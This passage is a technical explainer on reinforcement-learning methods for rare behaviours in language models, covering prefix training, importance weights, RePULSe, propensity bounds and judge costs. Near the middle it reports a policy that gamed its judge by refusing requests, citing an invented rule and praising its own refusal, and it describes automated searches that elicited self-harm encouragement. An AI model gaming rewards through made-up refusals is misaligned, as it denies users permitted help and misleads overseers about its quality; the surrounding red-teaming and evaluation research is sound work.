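Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), the method in *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems*, adds the first part of a human or model-written solution to the prompt and asks the policy to complete it. It uses the shortest part that makes some attempts succeed, and it mixes these prompts with the original ones. A script checks the final answer. The update does not train on the supplied text, because that text is part of the prompt. However, the policy often restates the partial solution in its reasoning before continuing, and the update does train on the restatement. The researchers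 think this is why the gain carries over to prompts without a partial solution.

The POPE paper tested its method on problems that the original model could solve at least once when shown part of the solution. Without that help, the policy trained with POPE solved more of these problems than one trained with standard reinforcement learning. The gain transferred less well if the supplied part made a problem too easy.

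Beliaev's AdaPrefix-GRPO adjusts the length of the prefix throughout training. It aims for a success rate of 50%, where the rewards in a group vary most. Let $\rho_t$ be the share of the solution that the policy receives at adjustment $t$, $s_t$ the measured success rate, and $\tau$ the target. The next share is

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+(\tau-s_t)\,\frac{\rho_t-\rho_{t-1}}{s_t-s_{t-1}}$$

The method chooses the next prefix length by extending a straight line through the last two measurements to the target success rate. If lengthening the prefix from 50% to 55% of the solution raised the success rate from 30% to 40%, and the target is 50%, the next prefix would be 60%. Harder problems get slightly longer prefixes than easier ones. During roughly the last fifth of training, the method shortens all prefixes to zero.

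Beliaev trained small models with prefixes on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems, then tested them without prefixes. On new problems from the same source, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was 2.1 times as accurate as one trained with GRPO using the same compute, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters was 1.6 times as accurate. On AIME problems, the ratio was 1.7.

The comparison doesn't count the roughly 37,000 rollouts used to measure the problems' difficulty beforehand. Prefixes also shorten what the policy has to write, so AdaPrefix-GRPO went through the data about twice while GRPO went through it once. Part of the gain may come from the extra pass.

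Mathematics suits this approach because a solution has many steps and a prefix can stop after any of them. The letter has only three relevant choices, with the probabilities assumed earlier (20%, 10% and 25%). Developers could work backwards through them:

| Where the prefix ends | Success rate with this prefix | Groups of eight without a success | Base rate without a prefix, once the policy has learned this stage |
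|---|---|---|---|
| After a mention of the new number | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| After the right number | 10% | 43% | 20% |
| No prefix | 20% | 17% | Close to 100% |

The policy never has to rely on full corrections that appear in only 0.5% of samples. This calculation assumes that the policy learns each stage completely, and that what it learns after a supplied opening carries over to openings it writes itself. If the prefix already contained the admission, every letter would succeed and the update would not train the policy to write the admission.

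### Sampling with an instruction and training without it

In the running example, successes are easier to get because the assistant usually admits its mistake when told to. Training then removes the instruction from the prompt and raises the probability that the assistant writes the same letter without it.

The simplest version is imitation, which here means a warm start with the policy's own demonstrations. The student models in *Open Character Training* kept their personalities without seeing the constitution, but they learned from another model's responses and from preference pairs, so the experiment supports the general idea more than this particular method.

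Developers could also add letters from the instructed assistant to the groups used in reinforcement learning. If two of the eight letters in each group came from that assistant, 99.5% of groups would contain a correction. In a typical group, both of these letters would succeed and the other six would fail. GRPO would then give each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58.

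As with contrastive pairs from two different sources, the update would reinforce everything typical of instructed letters. Some might refer to the instruction, for example by opening with "As requested, I checked my earlier answers", which would make no sense once the instruction is gone. The grader should reject such letters.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured how much instructed responses differ from the rare successes that a model produces by itself. They sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and collected those that contained, for example, a swear word or a mention of goblins. They then tried to imitate these examples with written instructions, fine-tuning, and steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. To pass, a method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10% of its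 responses.

They measured the mismatch by the KL divergence from the natural successes to the method's successes, with a cap of 50 on each response's contribution. On one task, where the base rate was about 0.006%, the results were:

| Method | Model runs used to set it up | Capped KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on natural successes | 3.7 million | 3.1 |
| Best of several instructions | 19,000 | 25.1 |
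| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 |

The steered model wrote mostly gibberish. Across all 21 tasks, instructions worked better than fine-tuning when the budget was a small number of model runs, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning caught up after about a million runs, most of which were used to find natural successes. Instructions also failed to match natural successes closely in tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

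Some behaviours are hard to elicit. When an LLM judge checked for responses that directly encouraged suicide, the rate under a plain instruction never reached the 10% threshold.

Xun and colleagues did not use these samples to train a policy that is not given the instruction, so it is unclear whether the gain would last without it. A good correction may still be a useful training example even if it is unusual. A large mismatch matters more when developers want to know what the model does by itself, or to reduce it.

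### Importance weights

Policy gradients assume that rollouts come from the policy. If they come from another distribution $q$, called the proposal, importance weights can correct the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

Here $f$ can be any quantity, including the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability. The ratio is the weight, which reduces the influence of responses that the proposal produces too often and increases the influence of those it produces too rarely. The formula holds only if the proposal gives some probability to every response that contributes to the average on the left.

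When the instructed assistant is the proposal, the weights for the four kinds of letter are 20 for repeating 47, 7.5 for silently using 48, 2.7 for mentioning the new number, and 0.0054 for admitting the error. Only about four in every 100 instructed letters repeat 47, but each counts 20 times. The next 100 might contain two or seven, which would change the estimate greatly.

A common measure of this instability is the effective sample size, the number of ordinary samples that would give about the same precision. As a share of the samples drawn, it is roughly

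$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]},\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

This is 5.7% for the four kinds of letter, so 100 instructed letters are about as useful as six ordinary ones for estimating the policy's average behaviour.

Differences in wording make the problem much worse, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose a letter has 200 tokens and the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The logarithm of the weight then has a variance of $200\times0.2^2=8$. If it is roughly normally distributed, the effective share is $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, so 10,000 letters have an effective sample size of about three.

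There is also a general limit. Since $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, and an average is never smaller than the exponential of the average logarithm,

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}\;\le\;e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)}$$

The same limit applies when the aim is to match only the policy's successes. If the KL divergence is 3.1, as for the fine-tuned model in the table, at most 4.5% of the samples count. If it is 25.1, as for the best instruction, at most about one in 80 billion count.

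One remedy is to sample half of the rollouts from the ordinary policy and treat the mixture as the proposal, since no weight can then exceed 2. Another is to move the proposal closer to the policy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance weights to estimate how often a model produces harmful responses. In its method, a steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, the proposal and the policy give every token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. Xun and colleagues found that a similar combination brought every method they tried it on closer to the natural successes.

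Even perfect weights would not speed up the learning of a rare behaviour by much. They correct the average exactly, so they reproduce the small expected gradient of ordinary training, including its factor $p$. An instructed letter with a correction has a weight of 0.0054 because the policy rarely writes one. The weights do reduce noise, however. If all letters of one kind were identical, estimating the 0.5% base rate to within about 10% would take eight instructed letters, compared with about 20,000 ordinary ones.

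To remove the factor $p$, developers must change the target of the correction from all of the policy's responses to its successes alone. The unnormalised weight of a response becomes $\tilde w_i=\pi(y_i\mid x)/q(y_i\mid x)$ if it succeeds and zero if it fails. Dividing by the total gives weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_j\tilde w_j}$$

The weighted average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ then estimates its average over successes, which is the gradient of $\log p$. This estimate is slightly biased with a finite number of samples, and the proposal must still produce samples close to the policy's natural successes.

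### Penalising harm that training seldom samples

A harmful behaviour becomes harder to suppress as it gets rarer. In the one-parameter model, once the rate is low, each further tenfold reduction takes nearly ten times as long as the one before. If training instead followed the gradient of $\log p$ downwards, each tenfold reduction would take about the same time.

RePULSe, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, introduced, applies this idea. It trains a second language model $q$ to produce the policy's bad responses and then lowers their probability under the policy. The policy's parameters move in the direction

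$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lowers the log-probability of responses from a target distribution $\sigma_\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The target favours responses that have low rewards but are still fairly likely under the current policy:

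$$\sigma_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favours low rewards. The program cannot sample from $\sigma_\theta$ directly, so it samples from $q$ and gives each response a weight proportional to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}/q(y\mid x)$.

At each step, the program draws one set of responses from the policy and another from $q$, and a reward model scores both. The program then trains the policy on all tokens of both sets and trains $q$ to match the changing target. The objective for $q$ penalises it for missing any kind of response that the target contains, because a harmful response that $q$ never produces would not receive the extra penalty.

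Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a target that included exactly the responses below a fixed reward, but it did worse than the graded target. They suspect the graded target helped because $q$ can still learn from it which responses are worse when none crosses the threshold.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 was trained to continue a single prompt with at most two tokens, so the total probability of swear words could be calculated almost exactly. PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

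They then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. For the larger model, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward (minus a KL penalty) and the frequency of bad responses. For the smaller one, it did so only where bad responses were already infrequent. It also did better than a version that sampled from the policy instead of a trained $q$. Models trained with RePULSe also generally resisted an automated attack better, although this test used only ten prompts.

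RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update. Every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the policy. This put it at little disadvantage because the other methods had nearly stopped improving. In settings with a weaker KL penalty, where training takes longer to converge, ordinary methods with twice as many passes through the data did far better than RePULSe.

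The same reward model supplied the training signal and identified bad responses in the evaluation, so the measured improvement may include bad responses that the reward model scores as good. All the responses were at most 100 tokens long, and the importance weights would become less stable with longer ones. If a model rarely misbehaves, there may be little signal for training $q$. Developers also need to keep $q$ secure, since they have trained it to be harmful.

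### A lower bound for behaviours too rare to count

A behaviour may be rare on average but much more common in response to certain prompts. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, uses reinforcement learning to train language models to search for such prompts. The search faces the usual difficulty, since nearly every prompt it tries fails to produce the behaviour and so gets the same reward.

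An earlier paper, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), used a judge's log-probability that a response met the criterion as a graded reward. It also gave the searching model a warm start by first training it to predict ordinary prompts from the target model's responses to them. But the judge saw only one response per prompt, which the target model wrote by always choosing its most probable next token, so the judge would usually miss a behaviour that appeared in 1% of random samples.

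For behaviours that a language model rarely shows, Transluce's propensity bound (PRBO) provides a smoother reward by sampling from a separate proposal model, as Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. The result is a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target model's responses meet a written criterion.

Bounds of this kind usually follow from a property of logarithms. Let $h(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly a response meets the criterion, $\pi$ the target model, and $q$ a proposal that often meets it. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

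$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[h(y)\big]=\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)+\log h(y)\big]$$

A program estimates the right-hand side without needing the target model to produce the behaviour. It samples responses from $q$, scores them with a judge, and calculates each response's probability under the target model.

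Suppose the target model shows a behaviour once in a million responses to one prompt and once in a billion to another. A thousand samples from each would almost certainly contain no example, so both prompts would get a reward of zero. If the proposal perfectly matched the target model's natural examples, the bound would be −13.8 for the first prompt and −20.7 for the second, so the search could favour the first.

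Averaging logarithms also avoids the extreme values of importance weights. For example, weights of 20 and 0.0054 have logarithms of about 3.0 and −5.2. However, the bound can be far too low. If $h$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and the proposal produces only successes, the bound falls short of $\log p$ by the KL divergence from the proposal to the distribution of natural successes. The search may therefore favour prompts for which the proposal closely matches the natural successes over prompts that elicit the behaviour most often. A response with $h=0$ would make the bound minus infinity, so either $h$ must always be positive or the proposal must exclude such responses.

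According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles Transluce, agents trained with the propensity bound found previously unknown behaviours in open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, later used automated searches to catalogue over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. *PosteriorBench* tested a selection signal from that work, which estimates $\log p$ minus the mismatch between the proposal's successes and the natural ones, and found it the best of four for choosing between instructions.

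Developers could add the prompts from such a search to the training set. The model would show the harmful behaviour more often on these prompts, so ordinary rollouts would contain examples for the reward to penalise. The improvement might not generalise to other prompts, so developers would need to test the model on prompts that the search had not found.

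## What each approach costs and when to use it

A reward that gives better results for the same number of training steps can give worse results for the same compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics with an extra reward for useful intermediate steps. They scored each step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reached the right answer. After equal numbers of updates, the extra reward gave accuracy 1.5 percentage points higher than rewarding only final answers. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. On an equal token budget, there were only 50 updates with the extra reward, compared with 584 without it, and accuracy was 14.3 points lower. With equal GPU time, it was 7.8 points lower.

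Correct answers were not rare in these experiments. A contrastive reward model needs no continuations. Most of the resources it requires go into obtaining the pairs and training, so a fair comparison has to include both, as well as every rollout.

### Rollouts per useful group

A group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. To get one such group, a developer with a yes/no judge must on average generate and grade

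$$n_J=\frac{G}{1-(1-p)^G}$$

rollouts.

| Base rate $p$ | Rollouts per group with a success, $G=8$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,004 | 1,032 |
| 0.5% | 204 | 233 |
| 1% | 104 | 135 |
| 5% | 24 | 66 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 64 |

Larger groups do not reduce the number of rollouts needed per success. An imperfect judge can make that number look lower than it is. At a base rate of 0.5%, the judge described earlier, which wrongly flags 2% of letters, would report a success in one group for every 44 rollouts, although only one group for every 204 rollouts would contain a real correction.

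*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang et al.) describes the same waste as a factor of $1/(1-p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the share of prompts without a success. This factor is about 25 in the running example. The paper's method, AERO, samples eight rollouts per prompt, adds a few more at a time for prompts where all have failed, and trains on a small selection. It cut training compute by about 48% for the same total number of rollouts.

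AERO would save less on a rare behaviour, because a success still takes 200 rollouts on average. If a group still has no successes, AERO replaces its observed success rate of zero with a slightly higher estimate, which gives every rollout the same negative advantage. This produces a gradient, but the gradient contains no information about which failure came closest to succeeding.

Wasted rollouts take the most time when the policy acts as an agent over many steps. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulator, where sampling took about 95% of training time and around 40% of groups were empty. Stopping a group after ten steps if its rollouts had taken nearly the same actions made training 10.7% faster.

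That rule could discard rare successes. It uses the average difference between all pairs of rollouts, and if only one of the eight rollouts succeeds, it appears in only seven of the 28 pairs. If the other seven are identical, the program stops the group unless the successful rollout differs from them in at least about half of its actions.

### Prices of judges and reward models

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, measured what different judges cost on HealthBench, where each response had about 12 criteria:

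| Judge | Tokens per response | Price per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17,093 | $99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5,498 | $0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5,514 | $0.45 |
| GPT oss 20B | 6,157 | $0.08 |

The two expensive judges used one call per criterion and longer reasoning, but most of the cost difference comes from their higher price per token. Gemma 4 26B used about half a GPU-second per response on the researchers' own hardware.

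Training with a cheap judge often produced a good policy. Averaged over medical, legal and financial tasks, the policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored one point below the best policy in each comparison. But a cheap judge can also make a policy worse. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on the hard medical questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08, even though this judge agreed with the expensive judges about as well as Gemma 4 26B did. Nobody trained a policy with the two most expensive judges, so it is unknown whether they would produce better policies.

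These results cover whole rubrics, so they are weak evidence about a single criterion that almost no response meets. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether computer-use agents have completed their tasks, found a larger gap between expensive and cheap judges on difficult cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of these cases and cost about $100 to run on the full benchmark, while the best judge costing under $3 was right on 57.0%. The cheap judges also tended to accept failures as successes, which is the more harmful error when successes are rare.

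The best evidence on how much compute it takes to train a scoring model comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges to predict a score directly, using about 164,000 examples. One pass through the data took around ten hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the best results came after one or two passes. Judges that reasoned before scoring took much more compute to run, occupying 32 GPUs during policy training, as many as the policy itself.

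The reasoning judges' extra computation did not prevent exploitation. Policies trained with these judges scored well with a stronger judge, but one did so by refusing requests, citing an invented rule against them, and praising its own refusal.

Pairwise judging multiplies the compute again. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues estimate that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates a separate win rate for each criterion, so five criteria would require 140 comparisons per group if the judge handled them separately.

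### The break-even point

Let $g$ be the cost of generating and training on one rollout, $j$ the cost of judging it and $s$ the cost of scoring it with a reward model. $F$ is the fixed cost of the reward model, including any rebuilding. If the reward model needs $n_R$ rollouts to achieve the same progress as one group with a success under the yes/no judge, it pays for itself after

$$N^\star=\frac{F}{n_J\,(g+j)-n_R\,(g+s)}$$

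such groups. If the denominator is zero or negative, it never does.

In the simplified model of the letters, the ideal contrastive scores brought about ten times as much progress per rollout, so $n_R\approx20$ and $n_J\approx204$. The example uses these prices:

- **Rollouts:** $1 per 1,000. Plesner and colleagues list about 24 GPU-hours for a run of some 97,000 rollouts, which comes to $0.62 per 1,000 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. The higher figure allows for idle hardware and failed runs.
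- **Judge:** $0.45 per 1,000 rollouts, the measured price of Gemma 4 26B.
- **Reward model:** an assumed $0.05 per 1,000 rollouts, because it reads each response once and writes nothing.
- **Pairs:** $20 to generate 10,000 pairs and $9 for the judge to check both responses in each.
- **Training the reward model:** $20 for about ten A100-hours, scaled down from Liu and colleagues' figure, at an assumed $2 per hour.
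- **Human checks:** an assumed $2 per pair for 500 pairs, or $1,000.

The last column below converts the break-even point into training steps with the yes/no judge, at 256 groups per step and a constant base rate of 0.5%:

| Situation | Fixed cost | Break-even in groups with a success | In training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human checks | $49 | 180 | 18 |
| People check 500 pairs | $1,049 | 3,800 | 380 |
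| Same, with two complete rebuilds | $3,147 | 11,500 | 1,140 |
| People check 500 pairs, rollouts cost 20 times as much | $1,429 | 380 | 38 |
| People check 500 pairs, the alternative judge is Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,049 | 38 | 4 |

When the policy is small and the judge needs little compute, human labour matters far more than computing time, so a developer may prefer to waste rollouts rather than build a reward model. With a large policy or a judge that needs a lot of compute, the computing time saved justifies the work of building a reward model almost immediately.

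The factor of ten is the least certain number here because it assumes ideal scores and describes one small update, which may not be a good guide to a long run. Singh and colleagues found that the update from their step reward pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient (average cosine 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But in a separate test with equal numbers of updates, adding the reward with a small weight made no meaningful difference, and a large weight reduced accuracy by 12.4 points.

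Pairwise judging has a lower fixed cost than a reward model with human-checked pairs. Suppose each comparison costs twice as much as one of Gemma's calls, because the judge reads two responses. Judging groups of eight in both orders then costs about $1.50 per 1,000 rollouts. If the policy learned as much from the comparisons as from the contrastive scores, pairwise judging would be cheaper than the reward model for about the first 360 steps. With groups of 64, judging costs about $13 per 1,000 rollouts.

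A warm start looks cheapest. Writing, judging and training on 2,000 demonstrations would cost about $5 at these prices, and having people check 500 of them would add about $500. If this raised the base rate to 20%, each group with a success would take 9.6 rollouts and cost 1.4 cents, down from 30 cents.

Choosing better prompts can also help. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training on the prompts with a predicted success rate closest to 50% raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another on the same token budget. The prediction needed only one pass over each candidate prompt. Doubling the initial learning rate brought nearly the same gain. Selecting prompts this way works for a rare behaviour only if some prompts already elicit it fairly often.

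### The cost of checking success

Developers also have to pay to find out whether training worked. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 600 letters contain no correction, the model could still be making corrections in up to 0.5% of letters. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no correction in any of them. The model that never produced the film quotation in 10,000 samples could have had a base rate of up to 0.03%.

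The limit applies only to the prompts that the developers sampled. Three thousand responses to ten prompts give a precise answer for those ten and little information about others. For a harmful behaviour, developers should use a new prompt for each response where they can.

The rule also assumes a judge that flags every real case and nothing else. A judge with a 2% false positive rate would flag about 60 of 3,000 harmless responses, which someone would need to recheck. If the judge detects only 95% of real cases, the limit rises to about $3.2/n$.

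Detecting an improvement can take more samples than ruling out a high rate. Developers need about 4,700 samples before training and another 4,700 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. If they use the imperfect judge without a second check, they need about 19,000 each time, because false positives hide most of the difference. Generating and judging all 38,000 responses would still cost only about $55 at the example's prices.

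### Choosing an approach

The next table compares the four approaches. The 5% boundary is a rule of thumb. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight contain a success, and most of the imperfect judge's positive marks are correct.

| Approach | Base rates it suits | Fixed cost | Cost to score 1,000 rollouts | Readability of the criterion | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rubric or judge | About 5% and above | Writing and testing the rubric | $0.08 to $0.77 with a cheap judge, $100 or more with an expensive one | High | Empty groups and false positives |
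| Contrastive reward model | Below 5%, if some failures come closer than others | Pairs, training and rebuilding: about $50 to $3,100 in the example | About $0.05 (assumed) | Low, because the criterion is in the weights | Rewards style or source |
| Pairwise judging | Below 5%, mainly in short runs with small groups | Instructions and test pairs | About $1.50 with groups of eight, more with larger groups | High for the instructions, lower for individual verdicts | Ranks equal failures by style |
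| Raising the base rate | Any, including zero if demonstrations come from elsewhere | Demonstrations and a short training phase, or a set of prefixes | That of the reward used with it | That of the reward used with it | The behaviour disappears without the help, or responses become less varied |

Some methods fall between a rubric and a reward model. Jiang and colleagues trained their rubric writer and judge mostly on preference pairs, so developers can read the criteria without paying for a large judge during training. Training the writer and judge matters, because two inexpensive commercial models that wrote and applied rubrics without it averaged only 42.1 on preference tests when they scored responses separately. The same models reached 71.3 when they compared responses directly.

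If the assistant shows the behaviour when instructed, a warm start is usually the best first choice because it requires few resources and developers can keep their existing rubric. A contrastive reward model makes more sense if demonstrations barely change the policy's ordinary responses, or if the behaviour is a matter of degree and the policy's failures differ in useful ways.

### Handing over from one reward to another

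Given these tradeoffs, developers would probably do best to use a warm start or a contrastive reward while nearly every group of sampled responses lacks the behaviour, then switch to a rubric once groups regularly contain both successes and failures. The rubric defines the target more exactly, and by then it gives a signal often enough to train on.

This sequence is an inference. A literature search found no experiment that switches from a contrastive reward model to a rubric, and none that compares the four approaches at controlled base rates. The closest evidence comes from programming, where the graded reward is the share of tests a program passes and the strict reward is given only if it passes all of them.

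Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on puzzles in an invented programming language. The model had solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. Training made no progress with the strict reward alone. With the graded reward alone, partial scores improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. When training started with the graded reward and then switched to the strict one, the success rate stayed below 1% for another 450 steps before rising rapidly to nearly 100%.

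The switch worked long before most groups contained a success. Each step had 48 groups of 16 rollouts, so even a 0.5% success rate would have produced about four successes per step. But those 450 steps used about 346,000 rollouts. A better graded reward might have reduced the number of steps, though this one had stopped helping by then.

A second study, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit. It used the graded reward for the first 256 of 768 steps and the strict one for the rest. The final model solved 40.6% of test problems on the first attempt, the same as with the strict reward throughout. Using the graded reward for the whole run gave a clear lead early in training but a final score of 40.9%.

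The model in the second study could already solve many of the problems, but this higher base rate does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The second study's training set included hundreds of problems that the model still could not solve after training with the strict reward, and training with the graded reward let it solve hardly any of them. Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress, because a crude program can pass many tests while a nearly correct one may fail most of them. In groups without a full solution, the resulting updates often pointed in different directions and cancelled out.

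A contrastive reward could have the same problem, which is another reason to track the base rate with a separate judge during the first stage.

Other results support parts of the sequence:

- In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a reward for exactly matching the correct answer stayed at zero for several hundred steps. A graded reward for overlapping words varied between responses by step 5.
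- *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first trained a student model to imitate a stronger teacher, which brought it to 75.4% on a mathematics test. Reinforcement learning with a strict reward then raised this to 78.5%, compared with 75.9% without the imitation stage. Success was common here, so the result supports warm starts in general more than their use for rare behaviours.
- *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes another method that begins by rewarding similarity to an expert's steps and later rewards only the outcome.
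- *RuCL* (2026) makes a similar change within a rubric, rewarding easy criteria first and harder ones later. Its theoretical argument is that criteria the policy can hardly ever meet add mostly noise at the start.

To decide when to switch, developers can run the rubric on every rollout during the first stage without using its marks as rewards. This would cost about $0.92 per step in the running example. They could switch when about a third of groups contain a confirmed success, or earlier if the contrastive score keeps rising but the base rate does not. In that case, they should either expect a long wait, as in the puzzle experiment, or go back and improve the pairs.

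The program could also switch separately for each prompt. It would use the contrastive score in groups where every response fails, and the rubric in groups where a second check confirms at least one success and one failure. Prompts on which the policy has already learned the behaviour would move to the rubric first. Groups in which every response succeeds would need no further reward for the behaviour. This variant is also untested.

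A policy may lose what it learned from one reward after training moves to the next. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, while the earlier criteria share the other half. A developer who switches from a contrastive score to a rubric could similarly keep the contrastive score at a low weight for a while, and raise the weight again if the share of groups with at least one success starts to fall.
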